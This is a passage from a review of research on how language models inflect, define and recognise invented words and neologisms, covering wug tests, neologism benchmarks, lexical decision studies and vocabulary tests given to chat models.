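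Four languages are very few for such a comparison. The models did better in Spanish than in English, which has three times as many speakers, perhaps because some English items resembled irregular nouns. For instance, both people and models made "sungus" into "sungi". The best-fitting statistical model combined number of speakers with complexity, and oddly predicted that the more complex of two languages with similar numbers of speakers would be easier. A safer conclusion is that these language models inflect new words less reliably in languages with little training text, such as Catalan.

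A model can match people's scores without generalising as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) studied Spanish verbs such as "poner" ("to put"). The stem of "poner" changes in "pongo" ("I put") and throughout the subjunctive, as in "pongas", but not in other present-tense forms such as "pones". Neither sound nor meaning explains why "pongo" shares its stem with the subjunctive. The researchers trained five small networks from scratch on Spanish verb forms, letter by letter. These networks were not chat models and had never seen ordinary text.

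The test used 15 nonce verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. People and networks were given two forms of a verb, with stems that alternated as in "bus-" and "but-", and had to produce a third. People used the expected stem 33% of the time. The networks did so 43% to 49% of the time when the mix of verbs in their training was close to that of real Spanish.

By that measure the networks did better than people, but not on the same forms. People scored highest on the "I" form, at 37%, and only 27% to 29% in the subjunctive. Three of the networks scored 79% to 88% in the subjunctive and at most 4% on the "I" form. They had learned a neat division between subjunctive and indicative that Spanish doesn't have. The other two did about equally well on every form. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues note that Spanish has no alternations like "bus-" and "but-", so the networks may have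 had trouble with the unfamiliar sound change rather than with the pattern itself.

### Rules or analogy

A speaker who says "wugs" may be applying a rule, "add -s to a noun", or imitating remembered words that sound similar, such as "bugs" and "mugs". Both would produce "wugs", so a correct answer does not show which one the speaker is doing. The adults who said "glang" look more like imitators, though Berko described their choice as a special rule for a small group of verbs.

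Researchers need a pattern that varies from word to word to separate the accounts. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) uses the endings "-ity" and "-ness", which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either ending.

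The study tested GPT-J, an open language model whose training text is public. The researchers fitted two simpler programs to the adjectives and nouns in that same text. One program infers rules from pairs such as "selfish" and "selfishness", then applies the most reliable rule that fits a new adjective. The other works by analogy. It stores every adjective it was fitted to, adds up the new word's similarity to those that take "-ity" and to those that take "-ness", and picks the ending with the higher total. Each program had two versions, one that counts each distinct word once and one that counts every occurrence.

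The researchers then generated 50 nonce adjectives for each of the four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns built from them appeared in the training text. They used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns. The table shows how often each program matched GPT-J's preference.

| Ending | Nonce example | Rules, words counted once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, words counted once | Analogy, every occurrence |
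|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The programs formed different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the rule program chose "pepulativity", because their most reliable rule puts "-ity" after "-tive". The analogy program that counts every occurrence chose "pepulativeness". One of the word's closest neighbours is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness".

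The table alone doesn't support Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-J works by analogy and that their findings refute the idea that it uses rules here. For "-ive", the best analogy program's lead over the best rule program is not statistically significant, so the evidence comes mainly from "-ous". Even there, the best analogy program disagreed with GPT-J on almost a third of the words, while guessing would disagree on half.

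Their other argument is that GPT-J was more confident about common real nouns than rare ones, for every ending they tested, including the most regular. If it built regular nouns by rule, it would not need to store them, and it should be equally confident about common and rare ones. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular nouns, but weaker evidence about new words, because a network could store the nouns it has seen and still use something like a rule for the rest.

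The study also compared the models with 22 English speakers. The analogy program that counts each word once agreed with people most often, at 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J agreed with them on 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 on 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, whereas these models give too much weight to words that occur often.

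If the analogy account is right, a model handles a word's construction through the word's likeness to real words. The effect of good form on fabrication may then be hard to separate from the effect of likeness, even in principle.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Most wug tests examine only a model's answers. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) changed the internal representation of an invented word, and the model's choice between "a" and "an" changed too. That choice depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter, as in "an hour" and "a university", although language models learn from text and never hear the words.

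Kim and Lee trained probes on small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma to tell from a token's vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound. The training words, such as "apple" and "banana", had spellings that agree with their sounds. The probes were also right about nearly all the words whose spelling and sound disagree, including 41 out of 41 in Llama, so they had learned to detect the sound rather than the spelling. The information lay along a single direction in the space of vectors. After the researchers removed that direction, new probes did no better than chance in cross-validation.

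They then made 500 nonce tokens for each model. Each token had no spelling, only a random vector that statistically resembled the vectors of real words, and the researchers varied only its position along the sound direction. The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw" followed by the nonce token. Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "an", so the model had to choose the article itself. As the token moved from the consonant end to the vowel end, all three models shifted from preferring "a" to preferring "an". Similar experiments shifted the models' choice of word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

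In ordinary writing, a model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. Kim and Lee found that its internal state at that point already contains a prediction of the coming word. When they altered the sound component of that prediction at the most effective layer, 84% to 90% of article choices flipped.

The models cannot have memorised an article for the nonce tokens, which had no prior use. The result does not settle the dispute over rules and analogy, because the choice of "a" or "an" is almost perfectly regular and both accounts predict the same answers for regular patterns. Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" but do not claim that the model contains a rule.

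They also asked the models directly whether the nonce noun began with a vowel sound. Moving the token along the sound direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. A model can therefore use information about a word when it writes without reporting it when asked. The same could be true of information about whether a word is familiar, so a model's answer to "Is this a real word?" may be a poor guide to what its internal activity contains.

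A word with no meaningful form is harder for a model to learn from context alone. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences with artificial tags in place of words to the models' training text. They avoided natural-looking nonce words because pieces of real words, such as endings, give away some of the grammar. For some kinds of grammar, the models failed to learn how a tag behaves even after up to 100 sentences that used it in the same structure with different words around it, though these models were tiny.

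### Answering without believing

A model can handle the grammar of a word it has no record of. This supports part of the first of the three claims about well-formed words, that a model interprets a word because of its form. The tests provide almost no evidence about whether a model takes the word to be real, because the task presupposes that it is. Pantelidou and colleagues tell the model that a sottle has appeared in a garden, and Ismayilzada and colleagues supply a meaning for "ihek". Many of the children Berko tested thought they were learning new English words. A model should answer "sottles" whether it treats "sottle" as real or as a game, and it gets no marks for objecting that sottles do not exist.

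Another result from Hofmann and colleagues bears more directly on whether good form makes a word seem real. In a set of 2,835 rare English words, people rated words made of recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than the rest. GPT-J gave these words slightly lower probabilities than the rest, and its probabilities mostly followed how often a word occurs in the training text. This counts against the idea that recognisable parts make a model treat a word as more familiar. But the words were real, and the probability of a word in a text is not a judgement about whether it exists.

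## Working out a meaning from a word's form

In a wug test, a model only has to produce another form of a word, which it can do without information about the word's meaning. Defining the word is harder. When a coined word appears without a sentence around it, its form is the only evidence of its meaning.

### Clues in the form

Morphemes are the most reliable clue. A noun ending in "-ist" probably names a person, and one ending in "-ism" is probably abstract.

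An invented word without recognisable morphemes may still resemble a real one. When de Varda and colleagues asked people to define pseudowords, one person described "teziels" as a food shaped like a pretzel, and another took "kittings" to be small cats born in a barn.

A word's spelling can also suggest which language it came from. English took many abstract nouns from Norman French, inherited many concrete ones from its Germanic ancestors, and builds technical terms from Greek and Latin pieces. A Greek-looking word therefore suggests science or medicine even to a reader who recognises none of its parts.

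The last clue is the word's sound. "Glow", "glitter" and "gloss" all begin with "gl-" and relate to light. Linguists call such a cluster a phonestheme. Unlike a morpheme, it plays no part in building words, and linguists have argued for more than a century about whether it carries meaning.

A model's tokenizer may break up these clues. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "glitter" into "gl|itter" but "glisten" into "g|listen", so "gl" stays together only in the first word. Models can still make some use of sound. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 invented words whose sounds were meant to fit their meanings, and speakers of various languages could partly understand them. The speakers guessed mainly from word length and similarity in sound to words they knew, and so did models that took the same test.

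### GPT-3 completes a dictionary entry

In *GPT Perdetry Test*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) studied whether a language model could define words that nobody had used. They trained a small network to spell English words letter by letter, then had it generate new strings. They removed any that looked unpronounceable, resembled an obscenity or turned up in a web search. Fluent speakers decided whether each remaining string looked like a noun, verb or adjective.

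The researchers then gave each word to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had no training as an assistant and continued whatever text it received. Each prompt was the start of a dictionary entry, consisting of the word, its part of speech in brackets and a dash. GPT-3 defined "perdetry" as an instance of inventing words, especially as a hobby, and "calcanism" as the study of lava, volcanic rock and ash. Malkin and colleagues rejected outputs that did not read like definitions, that reused the word itself, or that had sexual or violent content. They dropped a word after three rejections, which left 146 words with definitions. The results therefore cover only the outputs that passed this screening.

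To test whether the definitions suited the words, the researchers showed people two words and two definitions and asked them to match them. Some of the words were real: the researchers included 74 rare ones with their dictionary definitions. People chose the intended pairing 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When both words were invented, they chose it for 71% of noun pairs, 60% of verb pairs and 64% of adjective pairs. When both were rare real words, the figures were 80%, 65% and 70%, though some participants probably already knew a few of those words. GPT-3's definitions therefore suited its invented words almost as well as dictionary definitions suit rare real words.

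Suffixes explain only part of this result. Malkin and colleagues used GPT-3's probabilities to find pairs of words, such as "frequayer" and "endosman", whose definitions were almost as probable when swapped. Most of these pairs had no informative suffix, yet people still tended to match the words to their intended definitions. The remaining clues must be resemblance to other words, apparent origin or sound, but the experiment cannot separate them.

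A second test used 20 words from the Dictionary of Obscure Sorrows, a collection of words its author coined for unnamed feelings. Twenty-five people compared the author's definition of each word with one from GPT-3 and preferred GPT-3's in 40% of cases. The author defines "occhiolism" as an awareness of how small one's perspective is, while GPT-3 defined it as a belief that personal power increases with height. GPT-3's definition did best against the author's for "backmasking", but that is an established term for hiding messages in sound recordings. GPT-3 gave that meaning, so its definition probably came from its training data rather than from the word's form.

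### People define, models compare

De Varda and colleagues instead had people write the definitions and used language models only to measure how closely each definition matched its pseudoword.

To compare a pseudoword with a definition, the researchers averaged a model's vectors for the pseudoword's tokens, did the same for the words of the definition, and calculated how similar the two averages were. If people define pseudowords at random, a definition of "visk" should be no closer to "visk" than to any other pseudoword. The researchers deleted each pseudoword from its own definition and discarded definitions that shared tokens with it.

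The exploratory study reused 5,640 definitions of 499 pseudowords from earlier research. The researchers tested 18 models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), all small by current standards. In 17 of them, definitions were significantly closer to the pseudowords they defined than to other pseudowords. But the participants had first picked the most positive and most negative pseudowords and defined only those, so making that choice could have influenced their definitions.

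For the confirmatory study, de Varda and colleagues registered their plan in advance and used only the largest GPT-2 model, which had shown the strongest effect. They asked 200 new participants to define 400 pseudowords and 400 familiar words, collecting ten definitions for each. They avoided affixes longer than one letter, so participants had to rely mostly on resemblance and sound. The table shows how often the right item came near the top when the model ranked all 400 by similarity to a definition.

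| Position of the right item | Pseudowords | Real words | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55% | 5.6% | 0.25% |
| Top 10 | 4.1% | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Top 20 | 7.8% | 30.6% | 5% |

The effect for pseudowords is statistically solid but very small. For 92% of the definitions, the right pseudoword did not reach the top 20. The low scores for real words suggest that the method is crude, so the figures probably understate how much the definitions have in common. A separate check that did not use the pseudowords' vectors found that different people's definitions of the same pseudoword resembled each other more than they resembled definitions of other pseudowords.

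Longer pseudowords matched their definitions better, but the best matches came from strings whose letter sequences were moderately predictable, rather than from those that looked most like English. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a very odd string doesn't resemble any real words, while a very typical one resembles too many to point to a single meaning.

These results show that a model's vectors contain some of the clues people use, but not that a model asked about a pseudoword will interpret it as people do. Chen and colleagues found little sign of that in Italian. They asked five models which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word, then compared the answers with those of 60 speakers. Agreement ranged from 48.5% to 58.8% across models and prompts, and only one of the ten results was significantly above the 50% expected by chance. FastText, an older program that represents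 a word by its overlapping groups of letters, agreed with people 66.3% of the time. The models did better at matching a pseudoword to one of two real words, where their best result was 59.7%, about the same as fastText's 58.1%.

The contrast with GPT-3's success has at least two possible explanations. First, many of the words in Malkin and colleagues' test contained endings such as "-ism", while the Italian pseudowords offered weaker clues. Second, GPT-3 could pick any of the many meanings that would suit "drobbler", whereas the Italian test required the same choice that people had made.

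None of these experiments measured fabrication, because every task called for an interpretation, so supplying a definition was not an error. GPT-3 received an unfinished dictionary entry to complete. De Varda and colleagues told participants to supply a plausible meaning even for unfamiliar words, and excluded people who repeatedly answered "I don't know" or otherwise ignored the instructions.

### New words with a correct meaning

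GPT-3's definition of "perdetry" can't be checked, because the word has no correct meaning. Researchers can instead test a model's guesses on real neologisms. The best test cases are words that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, because the model should not have been trained on them.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 Korean neologisms with the year of their first known use. They asked 21 models to define 2,504 of them from the word alone. For 1,819 of these, they asked again and included one sentence in which someone had used the word. Another model compared the answers with reference definitions, and the table counts only full matches.

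| Models | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models | 34.7% | 11.1% | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| 8 open-weight models | 11.1% | 1.1% | 31.4% | 15.3% |

A model can correctly define a word from before the cutoff using either memory or the word's form. For later words it should rely mainly on the form, and the results fit this. The proprietary models correctly defined 19.5% of the later words whose meaning was transparent from their parts, 4.8% of the moderately transparent ones and 1.9% of the opaque ones. Some of these words may still have been in the training text, because stated cutoffs are not exact, but memory alone would not produce such a large difference between transparent and opaque words.

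The figure of 11.1% probably understates how often a word's form leads to the right meaning. The prompt instructed models not to guess and to write "don't know" for unfamiliar words, and the scoring counted that reply as wrong, so a model could have lost credit for a meaning it would have guessed correctly. The other 88.9% is not a fabrication rate, because it includes "don't know" replies as well as wrong definitions.

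A sentence of context helped the models more than any feature of a word's form. When the proprietary models could not define a word, they still picked it correctly from four options to fill a gap in a sentence 85.9% of the time. Looking a word up helped even more. In a small test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on words from after its cutoff, web search raised accuracy from 23% to 70%.

An earlier English test produced much higher scores. For *NEO-BENCH*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 neologisms that emerged around 2020 to 2023 and asked models to define 750 of them with questions such as "What is doomscrolling?" GPT-4 answered 83.5% correctly. The higher scores do not mean that models have become worse since then, because *NEO-BENCH* does not separate words from before and after each model's cutoff and includes terms such as "long covid" that quickly became common. GPT-4 also judged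 the answers, including its own.

### When the parts mislead

Working out a word's meaning from its parts gives the right answer when the word contains those parts in full and people use it in the sense they suggest. Blends and abbreviations often fail the first condition because they leave out some of what carries the meaning.

The Korean results show the same division. Among words that predate the cutoff, the proprietary models correctly defined 39% of derived words from the word alone, but only 28% of blends and 23% of abbreviations. One abbreviation, "naesegabul", takes syllables from a longer phrase. Models misread it as two ordinary words, "next life" and "advance payment". They also misinterpreted the Korean borrowing of "TACO trade", in which TACO stands for "Trump always chickens out", because "taco" is already a word.

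*NEO-BENCH* bears more directly on the effect of familiar parts. Zheng, Ritter and Xu placed each neologism in a gap in a passage and compared the likelihood models assigned to it with the likelihoods they assigned to 5,000 common words. Words built from existing pieces, such as "doomscrolling", ranked as more likely than other new words for new concepts, but models gave 9.1% more wrong definitions for them. The researchers attribute the ranking to the tokenizer, which splits such words into longer and more common tokens. The errors may have a different cause, because many of these words are also very rare. They made up 77% of the neologisms too rare to have a search history on Google Trends. The comparison therefore shows that a model can rate a word as relatively likely and still define it wrongly, but not that the higher rating caused the error.

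The most ordinary-looking neologisms are old words with new senses, such as "ice" for petrol cars that occupy charging spots for electric ones. In *NEO-BENCH*'s passages, such words were the most predictable kind of neologism, but models defined them correctly least often because they tended to give the usual meaning. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) give the Chinese example of "fish farming", which means keeping several romantic prospects at once. They tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, correctly defined 67.7% overall and 67.1% of the old words with new senses. A model can evidently learn a sense that the form does not suggest if its training text contains enough uses of it.

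Models can also misidentify how a word was formed even when they are given its correct definition. Kim, Jeon and Lee asked models how a neologism had been formed, for example by compounding or by abbreviation, and then asked again with the definition supplied. The definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy from 48.5% to 59.3% for words from after the cutoff, but only from 53.9% to 57.2% for earlier words. With the definition, 12% of the answers about these earlier words changed from wrong to right, 8.6% changed from right to wrong, and 34% were wrong both times.

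The researchers conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. This is plausible, but some of the pattern has simpler causes. Providing a definition added only 0.2 percentage points for words the models could already define, which is unsurprising because it gave them little new information. Many of the errors that persisted also involved categories that human annotators confuse, such as blends and abbreviations. The finding also applies to words the model has probably seen before. A coined word that merely looks familiar is more like the words from after the cutoff, for which a definition helped more.

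### From a guess to a fabrication

*NEO-BENCH* includes a case in which a natural reading of a term's parts leads to false information. Ordering an "angel shot" is a coded way to tell a bartender you feel unsafe. A model described it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream in a shot glass. "Shot" makes a drink a reasonable guess, but there is no basis in the name for whiskey or cream. Someone who relied on this answer could miss a request for help.

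If the model had stopped at "An angel shot is a drink", the reply would have been a wrong but understandable guess, although it would have sounded just as certain. A reader cannot tell from an unqualified definition whether the writer is reporting an established meaning or working one out. The same definition of "convulorrhea" could be followed by "at least, that is what its parts suggest" or by details about an invented neurologist. Starting with an unqualified definition may even make invention more likely, because in an encyclopedia such a definition is usually followed by facts, but none of the experiments on definitions tested this.

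Malkin and colleagues removed any such continuation from GPT-3's outputs by cutting each one at the first full stop or line break and deleting comments in brackets. One output for "perbroil" defined it as frying something gently on one side and added "early 1990s" in brackets, as a dictionary does to date a word. These rules would have removed the invented date but kept the definition.

Some invented details remained after the cleaning because they were part of the definition itself. GPT-3 defined "silicily" as "British theater jargon for a comic actor" and "wairl" as a type of Anglo-Saxon poem. For "zenosyne", one of the obscure sorrows, it gave "a classical name for iodide of potassium". The Greek look of "zenosyne" may have prompted the word "classical", but nothing in its form indicates that chemists ever used the name.

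## Telling real words from invented ones

GPT-3 defined "wairl" as a type of Anglo-Saxon poem, but the experiment did not test whether the model treated "wairl" as an established word. Studies of people provide the clearest evidence on whether good form makes an invented word seem real.

### How people reject invented words

Psychologists study how people tell real words from invented ones using lexical decision, the task of judging whether a letter string is a real word. Strings typically appear on a screen one at a time, and the person presses one key for "word" and another for "not a word" as quickly as possible. Researchers record errors and response times. If people take longer to reject one kind of invented word than another, that kind probably seems more real to them.

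Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, tested invented words such as "juvenate" and "pertoire". Both are real words with "re" removed, but "re" is a prefix in "rejuvenate" and not in "repertoire". People took longer to reject "juvenate" than "pertoire", and longer to reject "dejuvenate" than "depertoire". Taft and Forster concluded that readers separate a prefix from its stem before looking the word up, and that stems such as "juvenate" have their own entries in the mental lexicon.

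Comparing "juvenate" with "pertoire" also helps to separate the effect of a word's construction from the effect of its likeness to a real word. Each contains nearly all of a real word ("rejuvenate" and "repertoire"), so likeness alone does not easily explain why one is harder to reject than the other.

Psychologists call this the morpheme interference effect. The usual explanation, given in *Morphological Effects in Visual Word Recognition*, is that a reader who finds a known stem in "dejuvenate" must then check whether the prefix can combine with it. "Depertoire" contains no known stem, so the reader can reject it without that check.

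People can make many more errors when an invented word joins a real stem to a real suffix. In *Morpheme knowledge is shaped by information available through orthography*, people correctly rejected 97% of strings like "woodnels" but only 80% of strings like "woodness". They also took longer to correctly reject strings like "woodness", averaging 876 milliseconds compared with 760.

Other experiments found the effect in different age groups and types of word. *Morphological Effects in Visual Word Recognition* reports that children, adolescents and adults all accepted "earist" more often than "earilt". *Morphological analysis when morphemes are hard to detect* found more errors on structured strings whether the added morpheme was a prefix, a suffix, an element inserted inside the word or a repetition of part of it. *Morphological Processing as We Know It*, a review, reports that people take longer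 to reject an invented word when it begins with a real word, as in "footmilge", than when it ends with one, as in "thernlow".

People may accept these strings partly because they can work out a meaning for them. *The English Pseudoword Lexicon Project (EPLeP)* suggests that a possible stem and a possible affix are enough to make readers more likely to answer "yes", and that readers also try to interpret the word when the combination is permitted. An earlier study by Bonandrini and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, fits this account. A measure that explicitly combined a string's morphemes helped predict people's responses when they accepted an invented word, but not when they rejected it.

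Morphemes also affect judgements that people make without time pressure. In *Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords*, Needle, Pierrehumbert and Hay (2022) asked 1,440 people to rate invented words on a five-point scale for how English-like they seemed. A program generated the 8,400 strings from the sound patterns of single-morpheme words, so any morphemes in them were accidental. The researchers controlled for how common each string's sound sequences were and whether it closely resembled a real word.

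Seven-sound strings made up entirely of two real words, such as "facedummy", scored about 1.1 points higher than strings without such parts. Strings containing one real word scored about 0.3 points higher, and those with a meaningless stem and a recognisable suffix scored about 0.2 points higher. The researchers decided on this analysis only after noticing morphemes in the strings that people rated unexpectedly highly, but the pattern was similar for most string lengths. In longer strings, real words raised ratings more among people with larger vocabularies.

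A person can find "facedummy" very English while knowing it is invented, so a high rating does not mean they believe the word exists. Needle and colleagues also looked at real words with the lowest frequency count in an existing database, where people had rated familiarity from 1 to 7. The median rating was 4.8 for words with no recognisable parts, 5.1 for words with one, and 5.8 for words such as "manhunt" that divide completely into recognisable parts. They suggest that familiar parts make a rare word seem more familiar than it is, although people may have met "manhunt" more often than its frequency count implies.

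### Claiming to know invented things

Lexical decision errors are mostly quick slips, but people also claim to recognise invented terms when they have plenty of time to think. Psychologists call this overclaiming. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure it, in which people rate their familiarity with names and terms from fields such as history, science and the arts. The researchers invented about a fifth of the items. Someone who claims to know everything on the list scores well on the real items but also tends to overclaim, as their answers on the invented ones show.

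In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) tested whether feeling like an expert makes people more likely to overclaim. They asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms. Three of the terms, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented. The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more they claimed to know about these three terms.

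In another experiment, the researchers warned participants that some terms on a list were invented, but people who felt expert still claimed more knowledge of the invented ones. The researchers also gave some participants an easy geography quiz to make them feel knowledgeable. They then claimed more familiarity with non-existent places than people who took a hard quiz or no quiz, so feeling knowledgeable itself caused overclaiming.

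The invented financial terms are plausible because they combine words used in finance. The researchers varied how expert people felt, and their results show that a general sense of knowing a subject can lead people to claim knowledge of terms they have never seen. But the researchers did not compare plausible terms with implausible ones, so the results don't show how much the form of the terms contributes to these claims.

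### Comparing probabilities

Researchers test whether a language model can tell real words from invented ones either by comparing the probabilities it gives to them or by asking it whether a word is real.

*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) compares the probabilities that language models assign to real and invented words. The test used 1,000 common English words, which occur more than seven times per million words, and 1,000 rare ones, which occur fewer than 0.7 times per million. The program Wuggy made a matching nonword for each. For example, it turned "sending" into "monding", which has the same length and similarly common syllable sequences.

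The researchers gave each model a single space as context and measured the surprisal of each real word and its paired nonword. The model was correct if the real word had the lower surprisal, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They then repeated the comparison in a sentence that originally contained the real word, and again at a random position in an unrelated sentence.

They tested subword models, which split words by byte-pair encoding, and models that read one character at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for five of the models, first for common words and then for rare ones.

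| Model | Input | Word alone | Suitable sentence | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | Subwords | 66.6 / 62.5 | 90.5 / 85.5 | 71.4 / 77.7 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Subwords | 87.5 / 83.2 | 97.7 / 97.9 | 76.6 / 83.8 |
| Llama, 30 million | Subwords | 83.6 / 68.6 | 92.7 / 81.1 | 83.7 / 76.1 |
| Llama, 22 million | Characters | 99.0 / 93.3 | 99.8 / 94.7 | 99.0 / 92.5 |
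| GPT-2, 85 million | Characters | 98.7 / 97.3 | 99.8 / 99.4 | 98.0 / 96.3 |

Without a surrounding sentence, even the smallest character model chose the real word for 97.6% of common words. The best subword model, a Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, did so for 87.8%. A subword version of GPT-2 scored only 35.6%, so it usually chose the nonword.

A suitable sentence hides most of this weakness because the context also makes the real word more likely. After "She is", for instance, a model may give "sending" a higher probability than "monding" because "sending" fits the grammar and the likely topic, even if the model hasn't learned that "monding" is not a word. An unrelated sentence doesn't provide this help, and the subword models' scores fall again. For common words, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia does even worse in an unrelated sentence than with no sentence at all. Bunzeck and Zarrieß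 suggest that the model gives some other word a high probability there and a familiar word that doesn't fit a low one, sometimes lower than the nonword's.

The researchers conclude that subword models cannot reliably recognise words outside a plausible context, and that splitting words in advance interferes with learning them. But their scoring may account for part of the gap. They averaged surprisal over a word's tokens, which can favour a nonword with a predictable ending. Suppose a real word is one token with a surprisal of 10, and its matching nonword is two tokens with surprisals of 11 and 5. The nonword has the lower average, at 8, even though its total of 16 makes it much less probable. Character models mostly avoid this problem because a word and its matching nonword have the same number of characters.

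There are other reasons not to apply these scores to current chat models. The researchers' own models had at most 30 million parameters and learned from 10 million words, and even the largest Pythia is small by current standards. No large character models were available for comparison. The task is also easier than the one a chat model faces, because it only requires ranking "sending" above "monding". A user who asks about "convulorrhea" does not supply a real word to compare it with, and a rare but genuine medical term might have an equally high surprisal.

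### When the invented word looks more typical

If a model prefers real words only because they have more typical forms, it should fail when the invented word has the more typical form. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) tested this in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*. They trained eight small BERT-style models, two on ordinary spelling and six on text converted into speech sounds.

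To measure how typical a string sounds, the researchers estimated the probability of each sound from the two before it and added up the logarithms. They based these estimates on a list that counted every word once, so the score reflects which sound sequences occur in English words, not how often people say those words. They then made 4,129 pairs of a real word and an invented one. The two words had similar scores in about half of the pairs, and the invented word scored higher in the other 2,000. A model was correct if it gave the real word a higher total log probability, calculated by predicting each token from the others in the word.

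When the scores were similar and the real word was a single token, the models were correct 93% to 99% of the time. That accuracy is far higher than the subword GPT-2's for common words, which supports the suspicion that averaging affected GPT-2's result, although the models also differ in design. When the real word had several tokens, accuracy was 77% to 82%. The models had therefore learned something about particular words that typical sound sequences could not explain.

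This knowledge was not enough to identify the real word when the invented one sounded more typical. The models that learned from 10 million words scored 48% to 51%, about chance. With 100 million words and a larger network, the spelling model stayed at 50%, but the three sound-based models fell to between 40% and 44%, so they preferred the invented word more often than the real one. Ku and Pierrehumbert argue that the larger models had learned the sound patterns of English more precisely and so relied on them more. They trained each model only once and changed the network's size along with the amount of text, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

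In one widely used set of word pairs, the real word had the more typical sounds 70.3% of the time, so a model could beat chance by favoring typical-sounding words, without having learned any particular word. Bunzeck and Zarrieß made their pairs with Wuggy, the same tool used for that set, so their pairs may have a similar imbalance. If so, their character models' high scores could partly reflect a better grasp of English spelling patterns.

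The experiment provides the most direct evidence so far that good form can make a language model treat an invented word as more likely than a real one. Its relevance to fabrication is limited in two ways. The real words in the reversed pairs were chosen for their unusual sounds, which made them harder than most to recognise. Also, "good form" here means common sequences of sounds, whereas a word like "convulorrhea" seems plausible mainly because of its familiar medical ending.

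### Asking chat models whether a word exists

Researchers can ask a chat model directly which words it knows, using vocabulary tests designed for people. In some of these tests, people mark the words they know in a list that mixes real words with nonwords such as "plound". The nonwords help identify people who mark everything, much as the invented items do in Paulhus's questionnaire.

Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2023), in *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, gave an English and a Spanish test of this kind to seven chat models. For each item, they asked for a "yes" or "no" answer to whether it was an existing word in the language. The English test had 40 words and 20 nonwords, and the Spanish test had 60 words and 30 nonwords. They later excluded two Spanish nonwords because they appear in some dictionaries. The table shows the percentage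 of correct answers.

| Model | English words | English nonwords | Spanish words | Spanish nonwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 92.5% | 100% | 96.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama-13B | 87.5% | 95% | 96.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-70B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 95% | 96.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Bard) | 100% | 85% | 100% | 46.4% |

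In English, even the weakest models accepted only three of the 20 nonwords. In Spanish, Mistral-7B accepted every string, so its perfect score on real words doesn't show that it knew them. When the researchers asked what the Spanish nonwords meant, the models readily supplied meanings and translations. GPT-4 did this for 18% of them.

Martínez and colleagues attribute the weak Spanish results mainly to a lack of Spanish training text. Spanish made up 0.13% of Llama's training data and 0.77% of GPT-3's, compared with about 90% or more for English. They also suggest that a Spanish nonword may be a word in another language or match a spelling mistake in the training text. The Spanish test was also harder, because its designers wanted it to challenge native speakers, so training alone does not explain the gap between the languages.

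Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the chat models of 2025 or 2026, so the acceptance rates for 2023 models may be badly out of date. A repeat would need to ask each question several times, because answers can vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues asked newer models to match Italian pseudowords with meanings, the models gave the same answer in all three runs for only 16% to 60% of items, depending on the model and prompt. Judging whether a word exists may produce steadier answers, but confirming that would also take several runs.

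A good score on a published test can also be misleading. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 Paulhus's questionnaire to measure its tendency to provide false information. The model got a perfect score twice, so Speed dropped the questionnaire. Papers about the questionnaire had been in print for about 20 years, and the model may have learned from them which items were invented.

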